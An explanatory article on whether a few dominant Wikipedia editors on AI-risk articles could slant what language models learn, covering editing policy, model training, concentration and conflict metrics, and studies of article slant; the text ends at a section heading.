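# How editor concentration on contested wiki articles shapes what language models learn about AI risk

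## Wiki editing and language-model training

Volunteers write Wikipedia, a free online encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit. A large language model is a program that trains on a very large body of writing, then produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers commonly include Wikipedia articles in the pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns to predict words. For example, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together as one of seven domains in the public training data of the model Olmo 2.

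A few people write most of the text in some Wikipedia articles. Editor concentration is the degree to which a few editors account for an article's edits or for its surviving text. Surviving text is the words in a given version, each credited to the editor who first added it. If a few people write most of an article on the dangers of AI, and models learn from that article, those people may have some influence on what the models later say about the subject, and even about themselves. Whether they do depends on how the article is edited and how the models are trained.

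### How editors make a wiki article

A wiki is a website whose readers can change its pages. Each time a Wikipedia editor saves a change, the software stores a new version of the page, called a revision, and keeps the old ones. According to Wikipedia's help page on page history, a public list of these revisions gives the date and time of each edit, the editor responsible and a short summary, and readers can compare any two versions. Anyone can therefore find out which account added a sentence and when, but not necessarily who is behind the account. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline bars editors from revealing each other's identities against their wishes, even when investigating misconduct.

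Editors discuss changes to an article on its talk page. *How Did They Build the Free Encyclopedia?* (Ren, Zhang and Kraut, 2018) reviews 217 studies of how these volunteers work together. According to a later revision of the review, English Wikipedia had more than 44 million registered editors in January 2023, of whom about 1.1 million, or roughly one in forty, had edited more than ten times. Very uneven participation is therefore normal for the site as a whole, but this does not mean that any particular article has a dominant author.

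Editors who dislike a change can revert it by restoring an earlier version of the page. Usually, one editor makes a bold change, another reverts it, and the two discuss it on the talk page. If they keep reverting each other instead, they are in an edit war. Wikipedia's page on edit warring limits each person to three reverts on a single page within 24 hours, and editors who exceed the limit usually lose editing rights for a day. Reverting obvious vandalism, such as a blanked page, does not count toward the limit, but reverting a slanted edit does, because Wikipedia does not class slanted edits as vandalism. A contested article is one whose editors repeatedly revert each other over slanted content.

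Because the limit applies to each person, two editors who agree can make six reverts a day between them, while a lone opponent can make only three. This puts a single dominant editor at a disadvantage when reverts come quickly. But the rule doesn't limit how much of an article one person may write. An editor who adds material patiently and meets no opposition can end up having written most of the surviving text without reverting anyone.

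No editor-in-chief oversees this process. According to Wikipedia's page on administrators, administrators are volunteer editors with extra technical powers to block accounts, delete pages and protect pages from editing. They must not use those powers to gain an advantage in a dispute. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that hosts the site, leaves day-to-day editorial decisions to the volunteers and steps in only in rare legal or safety cases.

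### Wikipedia's rules on neutrality, sources and conflicts of interest

Wikipedia requires articles to keep a neutral point of view (NPOV), a phrase with a narrower meaning there than in ordinary speech. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, divide the policy into tone and due weight. Tone means that editors should not state opinions as facts, or facts as opinions. Due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. If most reliable sources take one side, most of the article should describe that side, so a neutral article need not sit halfway between two camps.

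Much then depends on which sources editors accept. Wikipedia's verifiability policy asks for independent, published sources with a reputation for checking facts, and editors consider the author, the publication and the publisher. A source may have a strong viewpoint and still be reliable. Editors decide case by case, without a fixed list of permitted sources, so whoever does the editing has considerable discretion. Johnson and colleagues concede that neutrality is hardest to maintain where a controversy is ongoing and the sources disagree, which describes AI risk well.

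The same researchers warn against judging an article by the leanings of its editors. Edits that look biased individually may add up to a fair summary, because editors with different views correct each other. This is a good reason not to treat editor concentration as proof of anything. But concentration might still matter, because this correction only happens if someone with another view joins and keeps editing. An article with one main author may be excellent, but other editors have corrected it less.

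Johnson and colleagues also insist that nobody can assess neutrality without a baseline. Slant is therefore a systematic lean in what an article includes, stresses or cites, measured against a stated reference, such as the balance of views in academic papers or in another encyclopedia. An article's measured slant can depend on the reference chosen.

An employee of an AI company who edits the article on that company has a conflict of interest, as does a paid staff member of an advocacy group who edits the article on the group. Under Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, such editors should disclose the connection and are strongly discouraged from changing the article directly, but they can propose changes on the talk page. Anyone editing for pay must name the employer, the client and any other relevant affiliation. Strong belief is not a conflict of interest under the guideline, although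 involvement in a campaign on the same subject may be. An unpaid editor who is convinced that AI will kill everyone, or that the idea is nonsense, breaks no rule merely by writing most of an article on the subject.

### The dispute over AI risk

People who fear a catastrophe argue that a system far more capable than humans might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist attempts to correct it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 percent. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless people build one in. Other critics think talk of extinction distracts from harms that already exist, such as biased algorithms and surveillance. An article can favour one side by giving it more space, citing its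 experts more often, or presenting its forecasts as established findings.

### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It calculates the probabilities using its parameters, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them.

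In pretraining, the developer runs the model over the corpus and, at each position, compares its prediction with the token that really follows. The penalty for a poor prediction is called the loss. As *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines it, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. If the true word in the example is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −log 0.08, or about 2.53. After each batch of text, the training program nudges the parameters in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Averaged over a text of T tokens, the loss is

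L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the terms after the bar are the tokens before it.

Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of this average, exp(L). A perplexity of 12.5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12.5 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means that the model gives the text higher probability (*Token Buncher*, 2025).

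If a model's perplexity on one group of editors' writing falls after training on that writing, the model has become better at predicting their text, including their vocabulary, the names they favor and the way they format citations. It may or may not have picked up their opinions, and perplexity alone cannot show whether it has. Finding out whether the model's answers have changed requires asking it questions.

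Next-word prediction can teach a model more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model repeatedly exposed to sentences like "The professor said that he" might come to associate professors only with male pronouns. A model can pick up a bias this way from what its corpus repeats, even if none of the sentences is false or expresses an opinion. How often the developer shows a source to the model therefore matters too. Developers upweight text they consider to be of high quality, which means they show it to the model more often than its size alone would give.

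Pretraining is the longest stage, but others follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers first pretrained the smaller model on about 5.9 trillion tokens. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and another 50 billion to help it handle long documents. Finally, they used post-training to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

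Post-training begins with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that the procedure is the same next-token prediction as before. Only the data differ: here, questions and instructions paired with good responses. The Olmo 3 developers next trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In one common version, a second model, trained on comparisons between answers, supplies the score. The training then maximizes

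E[R(Q, A)] − β · KL(new model ‖ old model)

where R is the score for answer A to question Q, E denotes the average, and the KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they stood before this stage. The number β sets how heavily that movement counts against the score.

Under the formula, post-training may remove a slant picked up in pretraining if the scoring favors balanced answers on AI risk. If the slant doesn't affect the score, it may stay, because the formula's second term discourages any change in the model. Token counts don't settle which stage matters more. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens. That is less than one percent of the pretraining total, but those tokens come last and bear directly on how the model answers people.

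Cost limits what researchers can test. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. Few research groups can afford to train such a model twice to see what difference one set of articles makes. They often fine-tune a finished model on the text of interest instead, which is far cheaper. That text then comes late in training and in concentrated form, whereas in pretraining it would be a tiny part of a huge mixture. An effect found by fine-tuning may therefore not appear in full-scale pretraining.

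### Four claims to test

The idea that a few wiki editors shape what models say about AI risk combines four claims, each of which could be false on its own.

1. A few editors dominate the articles on AI risk. Page histories can settle this. The claim fails if the surviving text is spread across many editors, with no small group accounting for most of it.

2. Their dominance slants the articles. Here a critic has to show a lean against a stated reference, and also that the lean comes from the dominance. The claim fails if articles with one main author match the reference as closely as comparable articles with many. It also fails if the lean stays the same whoever does the writing, since the likelier cause would then be the published sources.

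3. The slant reaches the training data with enough weight to matter. The claim fails if developers leave the articles out, or if they copied them before the slanted passages went in or after another editor took them out. It fails too if the corpus holds so much other writing on AI risk that the articles' share, even after upweighting, falls well below any dose known to move a model.

4. The model's answers or its self-description change as a result. Self-description belongs to model self-knowledge, which is what a model states or predicts about itself and about AI systems like it, whether true or not. The best test would compare two models trained identically, except that one saw the slanted articles and the other saw balanced versions. If both gave the same answers after post-training, the claim would fail for that text and that model.

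The argument fails if any of its four claims is false, so moderate confidence in each gives little confidence in the whole. If each claim has a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, all four together have about a 24 percent chance. It is also hard to infer Wikipedia's influence from a model's answers, because a model may have learned to sound alarmed about AI, or dismissive of the alarm, from news stories, research papers, fiction or its post-training. It might well answer the same way if Wikipedia had never covered the subject.

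## How editor concentration is measured

To measure whether a few editors dominate an article, a researcher has to choose whether to count edits or surviving words, and then how to combine the counts into one figure. Either choice can change the answer, and a measure that works well for Wikipedia as a whole can mislead when applied to a single article.

### Shares, effective editors and the Gini coefficient

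Suppose that n editors wrote an article's surviving text, and that editor i wrote xᵢ words. Dividing xᵢ by the total gives that editor's share, sᵢ. The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares:

Top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

with the editors in order from the largest share to the smallest. A top-1 share of 0.6 means that one person wrote 60 percent of the text. This is easy to understand, but it ignores how the remaining text divides among everyone else.

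The Herfindahl index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, takes every editor into account by adding up the squares of the shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is the probability that two words picked at random from the article come from the same editor. Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of editors. If four editors each wrote a quarter of the text, H is 4 × 0.0625, or 0.25, and the effective number is 4. Any article with an effective number of 4 is as concentrated as that one, however many editors its page history lists.

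The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of inequality in income or wealth, compares the editors with each other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where x̄ is the average number of words per editor. In words, G is the average gap between two editors, divided by twice the average contribution. It is 0 if all the editors wrote the same amount, and it approaches 1 if one member of a large group wrote nearly everything.

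Suppose five editors wrote 6,000, 2,000, 1,000, 600 and 400 words of a 10,000-word article. H is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0036 + 0.0016, or about 0.415, so the effective number of editors, 1/H, is about 2.4. The average contribution is 2,000 words, and the average gap between editors' contributions is 2,016 words, counting each editor's zero gap with themselves. The Gini coefficient is therefore 2,016 / 4,000, or about 0.50. Now suppose 95 more people each add one word.

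| Measure | Five editors | After 95 people add one word each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top editor | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| Share of the top three editors | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Effective number of editors | 2.41 | 2.45 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The newcomers have barely touched the article, yet the Gini coefficient has almost doubled because most of the editors now contribute very little. The coefficient can also fail by staying the same when concentration differs. It is 0 whether two people write half an article each or a hundred people write one percent each, while the effective number of editors is 2 in the first case and 100 in the second.

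The top editor's share of the surviving text is the best starting point for judging who controls an article, because it is tied to a named account. The effective number is a useful supplement but cannot replace the share. If one editor wrote 60 percent of an article and four others wrote 10 percent each, the effective number is 2.5. It is also about 2.5 if two editors wrote 44 percent each and two more wrote 6 percent each, although only the first article has a majority author. The Gini coefficient instead measures how unequal the editors' contributions are.

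All of these figures treat each account as one person. If the main author in the example had written half of the 6,000 words from a second account, the top share would fall to 30 percent and the effective number would rise from 2.4 to 4.3. People who edit without an account are even harder to count, because the software identifies them only by IP address, which may change or be shared by several people. But most of them edit very little, so miscounting them usually distorts the Gini coefficient much more than the effective number.

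### Counting edits or counting surviving text

An editor's share of an article's edits can differ greatly from their share of its text. Someone who reverts vandalism and corrects commas may make hundreds of edits without adding a whole sentence to the article, while someone else may paste in a 2,000-word section in a single edit.

*TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) traced every word and symbol added to 5.3 million English Wikipedia articles by October 2016. Only 38 percent of the 451 million revisions purely added text, while the rest removed or restored something. Of the 13.5 billion words and symbols added, 7.7 billion, or 57 percent, were still in the articles in October 2016. Counting edits therefore credits editors for a great deal of text that has since been removed.

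Surviving text is a better measure than edit counts of what a language model might learn from an article, because the model trains on the words that were on the page when the developer copied it. Edit counts are still useful, because an editor with a small share of the text but a large share of the edits may be deciding which of other people's additions stay.

### How WikiWho credits each word

Comparing each revision only with the one before it often credits text to the wrong editor. If one editor deletes a paragraph and another restores it, this method credits the whole paragraph to the editor who restored it. It can also credit a passage to someone who only moved it to a distant part of the page.

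To avoid this, de Alfaro and Shavlovsky proposed in *Attributing Authorship of Revisioned Content* that software should search the article's entire history for earlier appearances of the same text. They count only matches too unusual to have arisen by chance, and credit each word to its earliest plausible source. Flöck and Acosta (2014), in *WikiWho*, introduced a faster method with the same aim. A token here is a word or symbol in the article, which is not quite the unit that a language model predicts. As Flöck and colleagues describe the method, it works roughly as follows:

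1. The program takes the revisions in order of time, and splits each one into paragraphs, sentences and tokens.
2. It looks for identical paragraphs and sentences in all the earlier revisions, including text that editors have since deleted. Tokens in a matching passage keep their original author.
3. It runs an ordinary text comparison on whatever has no match. Tokens that this comparison pairs with older ones also keep their author.
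4. It treats all remaining tokens as new and credits them to the editor who saved the revision.
5. For every token, it also lists the revisions in which the token disappeared and those in which it came back.

Suppose that Ana writes "Some researchers fear that AI could escape human control." Ben changes "Some" to "Many", Cal deletes the sentence, and Dee restores Ben's version. Each has made a quarter of the edits. WikiWho correctly attributes eight of the nine surviving words to Ana, one to Ben, and none to Cal or Dee. But no measure based on word counts can show that Ben's one word changed the claim.

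Flöck and colleagues report that WikiWho attributes 95 percent of tokens to the right author. An older system, WikiTrust, was right for only about 50 percent on a small sample. In a 10,000-word article, a 5 percent error rate would mean about 500 misattributed words. Those errors could erase or double the share of an editor who wrote 400 words, but an editor who wrote 6,000 would still be credited with more than half of the article.

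Two features of the method matter for an audit. It counts formatting codes as tokens, including the brackets around links, so it may credit an editor who adds many links and citations with more text than a reader would expect. It also does not track text between articles, so when an editor moves a long section into a new article, it credits that editor with the whole section, regardless of who wrote it.

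Flöck and colleagues took around 25 days to process the English Wikipedia on a 20-core machine. A later version of the program, *wikiwho 0.3.0*, is a faster rewrite meant for large datasets. Processing a single article's history is also a far smaller job.

A dataset from October 2026 follows whole sentences instead of words. Joubert (2026), in *WPTokens*, tracked sentences, links, citations and other elements through the full history of 2.75 million French Wikipedia articles, up to April 2026. The program regards an old and a new sentence as the same one if

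d = 1 − 2m / (|a| + |b|)

is no more than 0.5, where m is the number of matching characters and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two sentences. A sentence can therefore keep its identity after someone has replaced about half of it. In the example, Ana's sentence would remain a single item that Ben had updated, and anyone who credited sentences to whoever first added them would give Ana all of it. Joubert has not yet checked the 0.5 threshold against examples that people have labelled.

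The two datasets also treat restored text differently. Joubert excludes reverts that exactly restore one of the previous 15 revisions, along with the edits they undo, so neither Cal's deletion nor Dee's exact restoration would appear in its sentence records. But if Dee had put the sentence back by hand while changing something else, Joubert would count the sentence as new and Dee as its author, while WikiWho would still credit Ana and Ben. Joubert publishes no top shares or Gini coefficients, though other researchers could calculate them for each article from its records.

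### Inequality across Wikimedia projects

*Early Onset of Structural Inequality in the Formation of Collaborative Knowledge, Wikipedia* (Yun, Lee and Jeong, 2016) covers all 863 Wikimedia Foundation projects, which include every language edition of Wikipedia as well as dictionaries, travel guides and an image library. It uses the complete editing history up to March 2016, covering 267 million pages, and totals the edits, editors, articles and bytes of text in each project.

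Larger projects had fewer editors per edit. The number of editors grew roughly as the number of edits to the power 0.70, the number of articles to the power 0.85, and the amount of text to the power 0.87. A project with ten times as many edits as another thus had only about five times as many editors, who each made twice as many edits on average.

Yun and colleagues then replayed each project's history to see when this inequality arose. The Gini coefficient for edits per editor had typically risen above 0.8 by about the first 10,000 edits, and it stayed high afterward. Some caution is needed in reading this figure, because having many people who edit only once or twice can raise the coefficient by itself, as the 95 one-word editors in the example do.

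They also found, more tellingly, that the most active editors tend to stay the most active. Of the editors in the most active tenth during the 10,000 edits before a project's millionth, 58.1 percent were in the top tenth again over the next 10,000. If activity had been random, only about 10 percent would have been. As projects grew, the work within each stretch of 10,000 edits became more evenly spread, but the cumulative totals remained as unequal as before because the early leaders kept editing.

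A simulation helped to explain this. In the model, an editor who gets a chance to edit takes it with probability

P = min{1, a · (t − b)^(−d) · [1 + e^(−(t − c)/τ)]}

where a is the number of edits the person has already made, t is the current time, and b and c are the times of the first and latest edits. The number d sets how fast enthusiasm fades, and τ sets how long the stimulus of a recent edit lasts. People who have edited more are thus more likely to edit again. With d at 0.8, the simulated wiki became about as unequal as the real ones, even though its editors never communicated or put pressure on each other. High concentration is therefore weak evidence that anyone set out to take over, since attachment to one's own past work could produce it.

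None of this describes individual articles. A project's busiest editors may never edit a given article, and its main author may rarely edit anything else. In *Intellectual interchanges in the history of the massive online open-editing encyclopedia, Wikipedia*, Yun, Lee and Jeong (2015) examined English Wikipedia page by page, using its history up to December 2014. They divided each page's numbers of edits and editors by its age, and found that the pages fell into two groups. The "democratic" group had about 0.9 editors per edit, or nine editors for every ten edits, and the "dictatorial" group had about 0.5.

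"Dictatorial" is a strong word for that ratio, which doesn't by itself show how evenly the edits were divided. If five people make ten edits, one may have made six and the others one each, or each may have made two. In a sample of 678,255 pages, the researchers did find that editing was more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, where there were fewer editors per edit. The coefficient hardly varied with page length. But it also measures edits rather than text, so one person may have written almost all of a page that has ten edits by nine people.

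It is also unclear which pages the finding covers. Yun and colleagues counted 34.5 million articles, but nearly two years later Flöck and colleagues found only 5.3 million after leaving out redirects and discussion pages, so most of the 34.5 million can't have been ordinary articles. For the Gini calculation, Yun and colleagues kept only pages whose titles matched a single word in a database of Google's scanned books, which would exclude a title such as "AI alignment". Their work shows that the number of editors per edit varies in a regular way across the site, but it doesn't measure how often a single editor dominates an article.

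### Edit wars and the controversy score M

Concentration measures describe who contributed to an article, but not whether the contributors fought. Counting reverts is a poor way to find out, because editors also use them to undo vandalism. *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues, 2011) counted reverts that were visible in both the text and the editors' comments. It found almost 1,500 on the page about Benjamin Franklin, which was peaceful but attracted vandals, and only 652 on the page about the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both Korea and Japan claim.

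The researchers therefore built a score, M, designed to separate disputes from the removal of vandalism. They start with mutual reverts, in which two editors have each reverted the other, and give each pair a weight equal to the edit count of whichever editor has made fewer edits to the article. Vandals rarely last long enough to make many edits, so reverts of vandalism add little. The researchers then drop the pair at the top, to exclude private feuds between two people, add up the remaining weights and multiply by E, the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts:

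M = E × Σ min(N_d, N_r)

Here N_d and N_r are the total edits to the article by the reverted editor and the reverting editor.

In an example with four editors who have made 400, 300, 50 and 5 edits, the first has exchanged reverts with the second and third, and the second with the fourth. The three pairs have weights of 300, 50 and 5. Without the top pair, the weights sum to 55, so M is 4 × 55, or 220. If the third editor had made 250 edits instead of 50, M would be 1,020. If only the first two editors had exchanged reverts, M would be 0.

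Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, calculated M for articles in the English Wikipedia as of January 2010 and classed those scoring above 1,000 as controversial. About 12,000 of the 3.2 million articles (0.4 percent) passed that threshold, and fewer than 100 scored above a million.

Human checks suggest that the usual cutoff, an M of 1,000, is rough. Sumi and colleagues had people read random samples of 30 articles at various levels of M. The readers judged 29 of the 30 articles controversial at a score of about 5,600, but only 18 at 1,000. The researchers estimated that about 24,000 articles with scores above 50 were controversial and that only 9,000 of these scored above 1,000, so the cutoff misses more than half of them. M works best for ranking the fiercest disputes. Across five language editions, 95 percent of the 30 articles with the highest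 M were controversial, compared with 61 percent of the 30 with the most edits.

Yasseri and colleagues also measured how much of each article's conflict came from a few editors. They calculated M using only the five pairs of editors with the most mutual reverts, then divided the result by the article's full M. This top-5-pair ratio was above 0.5 for many articles over long periods, and they concluded that a few editors carry on most edit wars. The high ratios are partly a matter of arithmetic, since any article with five or fewer such pairs must have a ratio of 1. The ratio fell below 0.5 only in articles with M above 1,000 and more than 10,000 edits. The conclusion is weakest for the most persistent edit wars, in which new editors kept arriving to replace those who had left.

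### Why a quietly controlled article scores low

An article with one dominant editor has an M of zero if nobody else tries to change it, but M can also stay low when others try and fail.

Suppose that an editor with 800 edits reverts forty newcomers, who then give up. None of the reverts is mutual, so M is 0. Suppose instead that five of the newcomers, each with three edits in all, revert the dominant editor once before leaving. The formula discards the top pair, which leaves four pairs with a weight of 3 each. Six editors are involved, so M is 6 × 12, or 72. A long struggle between the dominant editor and a single rival would give 0, because the only pair would be discarded. The rules that exclude vandalism and personal feuds from the score also exclude reasonable objections from newcomers.

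One-sided reverting of this kind is common. Yasseri's (2025) review of research on these conflicts, *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, describes "serial attacks", in which one editor repeatedly reverts another. The attacker is often the more experienced editor, whereas editors who revert each other tend to have similar experience. M counts only mutual reverts and weights them by the less active editor's record, so it mostly detects conflicts between editors with similar experience.

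It also depends on exact reverts, which make the page identical to an earlier version. An editor can undo most of someone's work while changing a few other words, and M will not count it. Flöck and colleagues found that 15 percent of revisions completely undid an earlier one, while 51 percent undid one in part. Many partial reversals are harmless corrections, so these figures don't show how much conflict the method misses. Still, editors routinely remove text without an exact revert. In Joubert's sample record for the French article "Miss France 2000", contributors deleted 261 pieces of content, but there were only two reverts between different editors.

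A measure that tracks individual words can still miss a dominant editor's removals. Flöck and colleagues devised a conflict score that adds up how often editors deleted and reinserted each word now in an article. The score leaves out a word's first deletion, to ignore corrections that nobody disputes. If a dominant editor removes a newcomer's paragraph and nobody restores it, the score doesn't change.

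A study that used M to choose articles before measuring concentration would therefore tend to miss the articles that one person controls most firmly. A researcher could find those by first measuring the top editor's share of the surviving text, whatever the level of conflict, and then checking who deleted whose work. Joubert's software supports this by linking two editors whenever one deletes something the other added. If almost all the links run from the main author to other editors, the main author may be keeping others out or just removing poor additions. The researcher would have to read the deleted passages to tell which.

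## Whether dominant editors slant articles

A dominant editor does not necessarily slant an article. One careful expert might write a fairer account than a crowd, whose members may all lean the same way or fight over favorite claims. If dominance does cause slant, articles in which the top editor has a larger share should differ more from a stated reference than similar articles do, rather than equally or less.

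Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2016), in *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators*, offer a simple model of how a crowd's opinions combine. Opinions range from −D at one extreme to R at the other, with 0 as neutral, and an article's slant is the average of the opinions that people contribute. If contributors come at random from the whole range, the slant approaches

(R − D) / 2

as their number grows. This is zero only if the two extremes are equally far from neutral. With D at 1 and R at 0.6, a large crowd would give the article a slant of −0.2.

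The outcome changes if people choose articles according to their opinions. If they join only articles that already lean their way, the first contributor sets the direction, and the slant approaches −D/2 or R/2, which is −0.5 or 0.3 in the example. If they join articles that lean against them, the slant approaches zero.

By the same numbers, a sole author picked at random from this range would be about 0.43 from neutral on average, more than twice as far as the large random crowd. But one author in four would be closer to neutral than that crowd. Articles with a single author should therefore vary more in slant than articles by the crowd. The model ignores expertise, which might make a sole author more likely to be closer to neutral than the crowd.

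### Partisan phrases in articles on American politics

Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*, tested whether articles on American politics are more neutral when more people have edited them. They adapted a method that the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had devised for newspapers:

1. Gentzkow and Shapiro searched the 2005 record of the US Congress for phrases that one party used more than the other, and selected 1,000. Democrats were more likely to say "civil rights" or "trade deficit", and Republicans "illegal immigration" or "border security".
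2. They gave each phrase a value for how strongly it leans toward one party.
3. Greenstein and Zhu used these values to score each Wikipedia article. A negative score means that the article's language leans Democratic, and a positive score that it leans Republican.
4. They ignored the sign to get what they call bias, so articles scoring −0.3 and 0.3 both have a bias of 0.3.

Only 28,382 of the 70,668 articles contained any of the phrases in January 2011, and 11,524 of those contained just one, so a short article's score may depend on a single phrase. An article that names a civil rights law could count as leaning Democratic, whatever it says about the law.

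Greenstein and Zhu compared about 238,000 versions of these articles from different dates, adjusting for factors including topic, age and the number of listed phrases. Having about 330 more contributors (one standard deviation) was associated with 18 percent less bias, a difference of about 0.04 from the 2010 average of 0.21. Having about 800 more revisions (also one standard deviation) was associated with 12 percent more bias, perhaps because disputed articles attract edit wars.

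The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl index of each article's revisions, which measures how concentrated the edits were among editors. Less concentrated articles were slightly more biased, by 6 percent for each standard deviation drop in the index (0.3 on its scale from 0 to 1). If dominance caused slant, they should have been less biased, so this is evidence against a simple link between concentration and slant. The evidence is weak because the effect is small and the index counts edits, so it may miss an editor who wrote most of the text in a few long contributions.

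They also found evidence that an article's first author may have a lasting influence. Of the 12,902 articles whose slant they could measure in both an early and a recent version, only 9 percent slanted the opposite way in the later one. The average slant score moved from −0.53 in 2002 to −0.07 in 2010, but mainly because people wrote new articles that leaned the other way. Most articles also had little chance of being corrected, because about 3 percent of them received half of all revisions.

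### Whether opponents edit the same articles

In the model, a crowd produces a neutral article most reliably when people edit articles they disagree with. To see whether they do, Greenstein and colleagues followed 2.9 million contributors to 70,305 articles on American politics. They scored each contributor by how much that person's edits changed an article's slant on average. About 93 percent of contributors scored zero. The rest were 8 percent more likely to edit an article with the opposite slant to their own than one with the same slant.

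Contributors also became less partisan. Of those who leaned toward a party in the first half of their time on Wikipedia, more than 70 percent were neutral in the second half. But most people edit rarely, so someone who made one slanted edit and then a few that used none of the listed phrases would count as having become neutral.

The scoring may also exaggerate editors' preference for articles with the opposite slant. Deleting a Democratic phrase pushes an article's score toward the Republican side, and an article that leans Democratic has more such phrases to delete. An editor doing routine trimming could therefore be scored as Republican. Johnson and colleagues point out that nobody has checked these scores against what editors say about their own politics.

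Even if the preference for opposing articles is real, it was weaker among the most active tenth of editors, who made 74 percent of the contributions, than among people who edited only once. However, three edits were enough to put someone in that tenth, so few of its members can have dominated an article.

*A productive clash of perspectives?* (Jirschitzka, Kimmerle and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite preference in 389 German Wikipedia articles on alternative medicine and nutrition. Editors mostly chose articles close to their own position. The researchers trained a program to classify each changed paragraph as favoring conventional medicine, favoring alternative medicine or neutral, then used 19,437 edits that took a side to place every article and editor on a scale from 0 (conventional) to 1 (alternative). The editors most favorable to alternative medicine made 168 edits to the articles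 most favorable to it, compared with about 66 expected by chance.

These researchers also found that articles with more edits were closer to the middle of the scale. The correlation between the logarithm of an article's edit count and its distance from the midpoint was −0.51, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But averaging alone would produce a correlation like this. If every edit were a coin toss between the two sides, an article with four edits would be 0.19 from the midpoint on average, and one with 100 edits would be 0.04 from it.

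A comparison of the first 50 such edits in each of 98 articles avoids the problem, because every article then has the same number. Having more authors went with better balance only in articles that leaned toward conventional medicine, and having authors with more varied views helped only in articles that leaned toward alternative medicine. All the factors together explained 22 percent of the differences in balance.

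Even these results are tentative, because the program and a human rater agreed on only 61 percent of the changes in a sample. Also, an article at the midpoint of the scale would still be slanted under the due weight rule if most reliable medical sources rejected the treatment.

### Mixed teams and experienced editors

Some researchers have compared the editors of good and bad articles without measuring slant directly. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) examined about 230,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by how much that editor had written in articles on American liberalism and American conservatism. They measured the polarization of an article's editors as the variance of their scores. A program developed by Wikimedia staff graded the articles from "stub" (the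 most basic) to "featured article" (the best).

More polarized teams had better articles. In politics, a one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19. But a full unit is the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and one split evenly between the two extremes, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12 percent in politics and about 3 percent in social issues and science.

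In the same analysis, political articles with more editors tended to have lower grades than others with the same length, number of edits and polarization (odds ratio 0.41, where a ratio below 1 means lower quality). Articles on social issues and science showed the same pattern. A given amount of editing therefore tended to produce better articles when fewer people did it, provided that their politics were equally mixed.

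Discussions on talk pages may explain why mixed teams do better. The most polarized third of teams discussed a 5.6 percent narrower range of subjects than the least polarized third, but used a 23.4 percent wider vocabulary. They also cited Wikipedia's policies more often and had fewer outbursts. They may have written better articles because, unlike a sole author, they had to defend disputed wording to someone who disagreed.

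These results concern quality, and a well-organized, well-referenced article could still favor one side. The score for editors' politics is also rough. Among 28 American editors who named a party in a survey, its correlation with their stated allegiance was 0.35.

The breadth of an editor's experience may matter too. Holtz, Fetahu and Kimmerle (2018), in *Effects of Contributor Experience on the Quality of Health-Related Wikipedia Articles*, looked for warning tags in the histories of 10,265 English articles on health. Editors add these tags to articles they consider unbalanced, inaccurate, contradictory, confusing or not neutral. Only 96 of the articles had ever been tagged. The editors of the tagged articles had worked on fewer different articles than the editors of untagged ones, but had made about as many edits in total.

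An expert who edits only one article might therefore be a greater risk than a generalist, even if both have made thousands of edits. The difference is modest, however. A statistical model that included breadth of experience scored 0.17 on a measure of fit from 0 to 1, while a model that instead used total edits, which had no detectable effect, scored 0.15.

Tagged articles also had more editors, 192 on average compared with 27 for the others. Controversial subjects attract both editors and complaints, so this difference doesn't show that having more editors makes articles worse. Of the 99 tagged articles in the full sample, which included very short articles, 41 were about politics or legislation. An article with one author might never get a tag because nobody has looked at it critically.

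### When one camp defeats another

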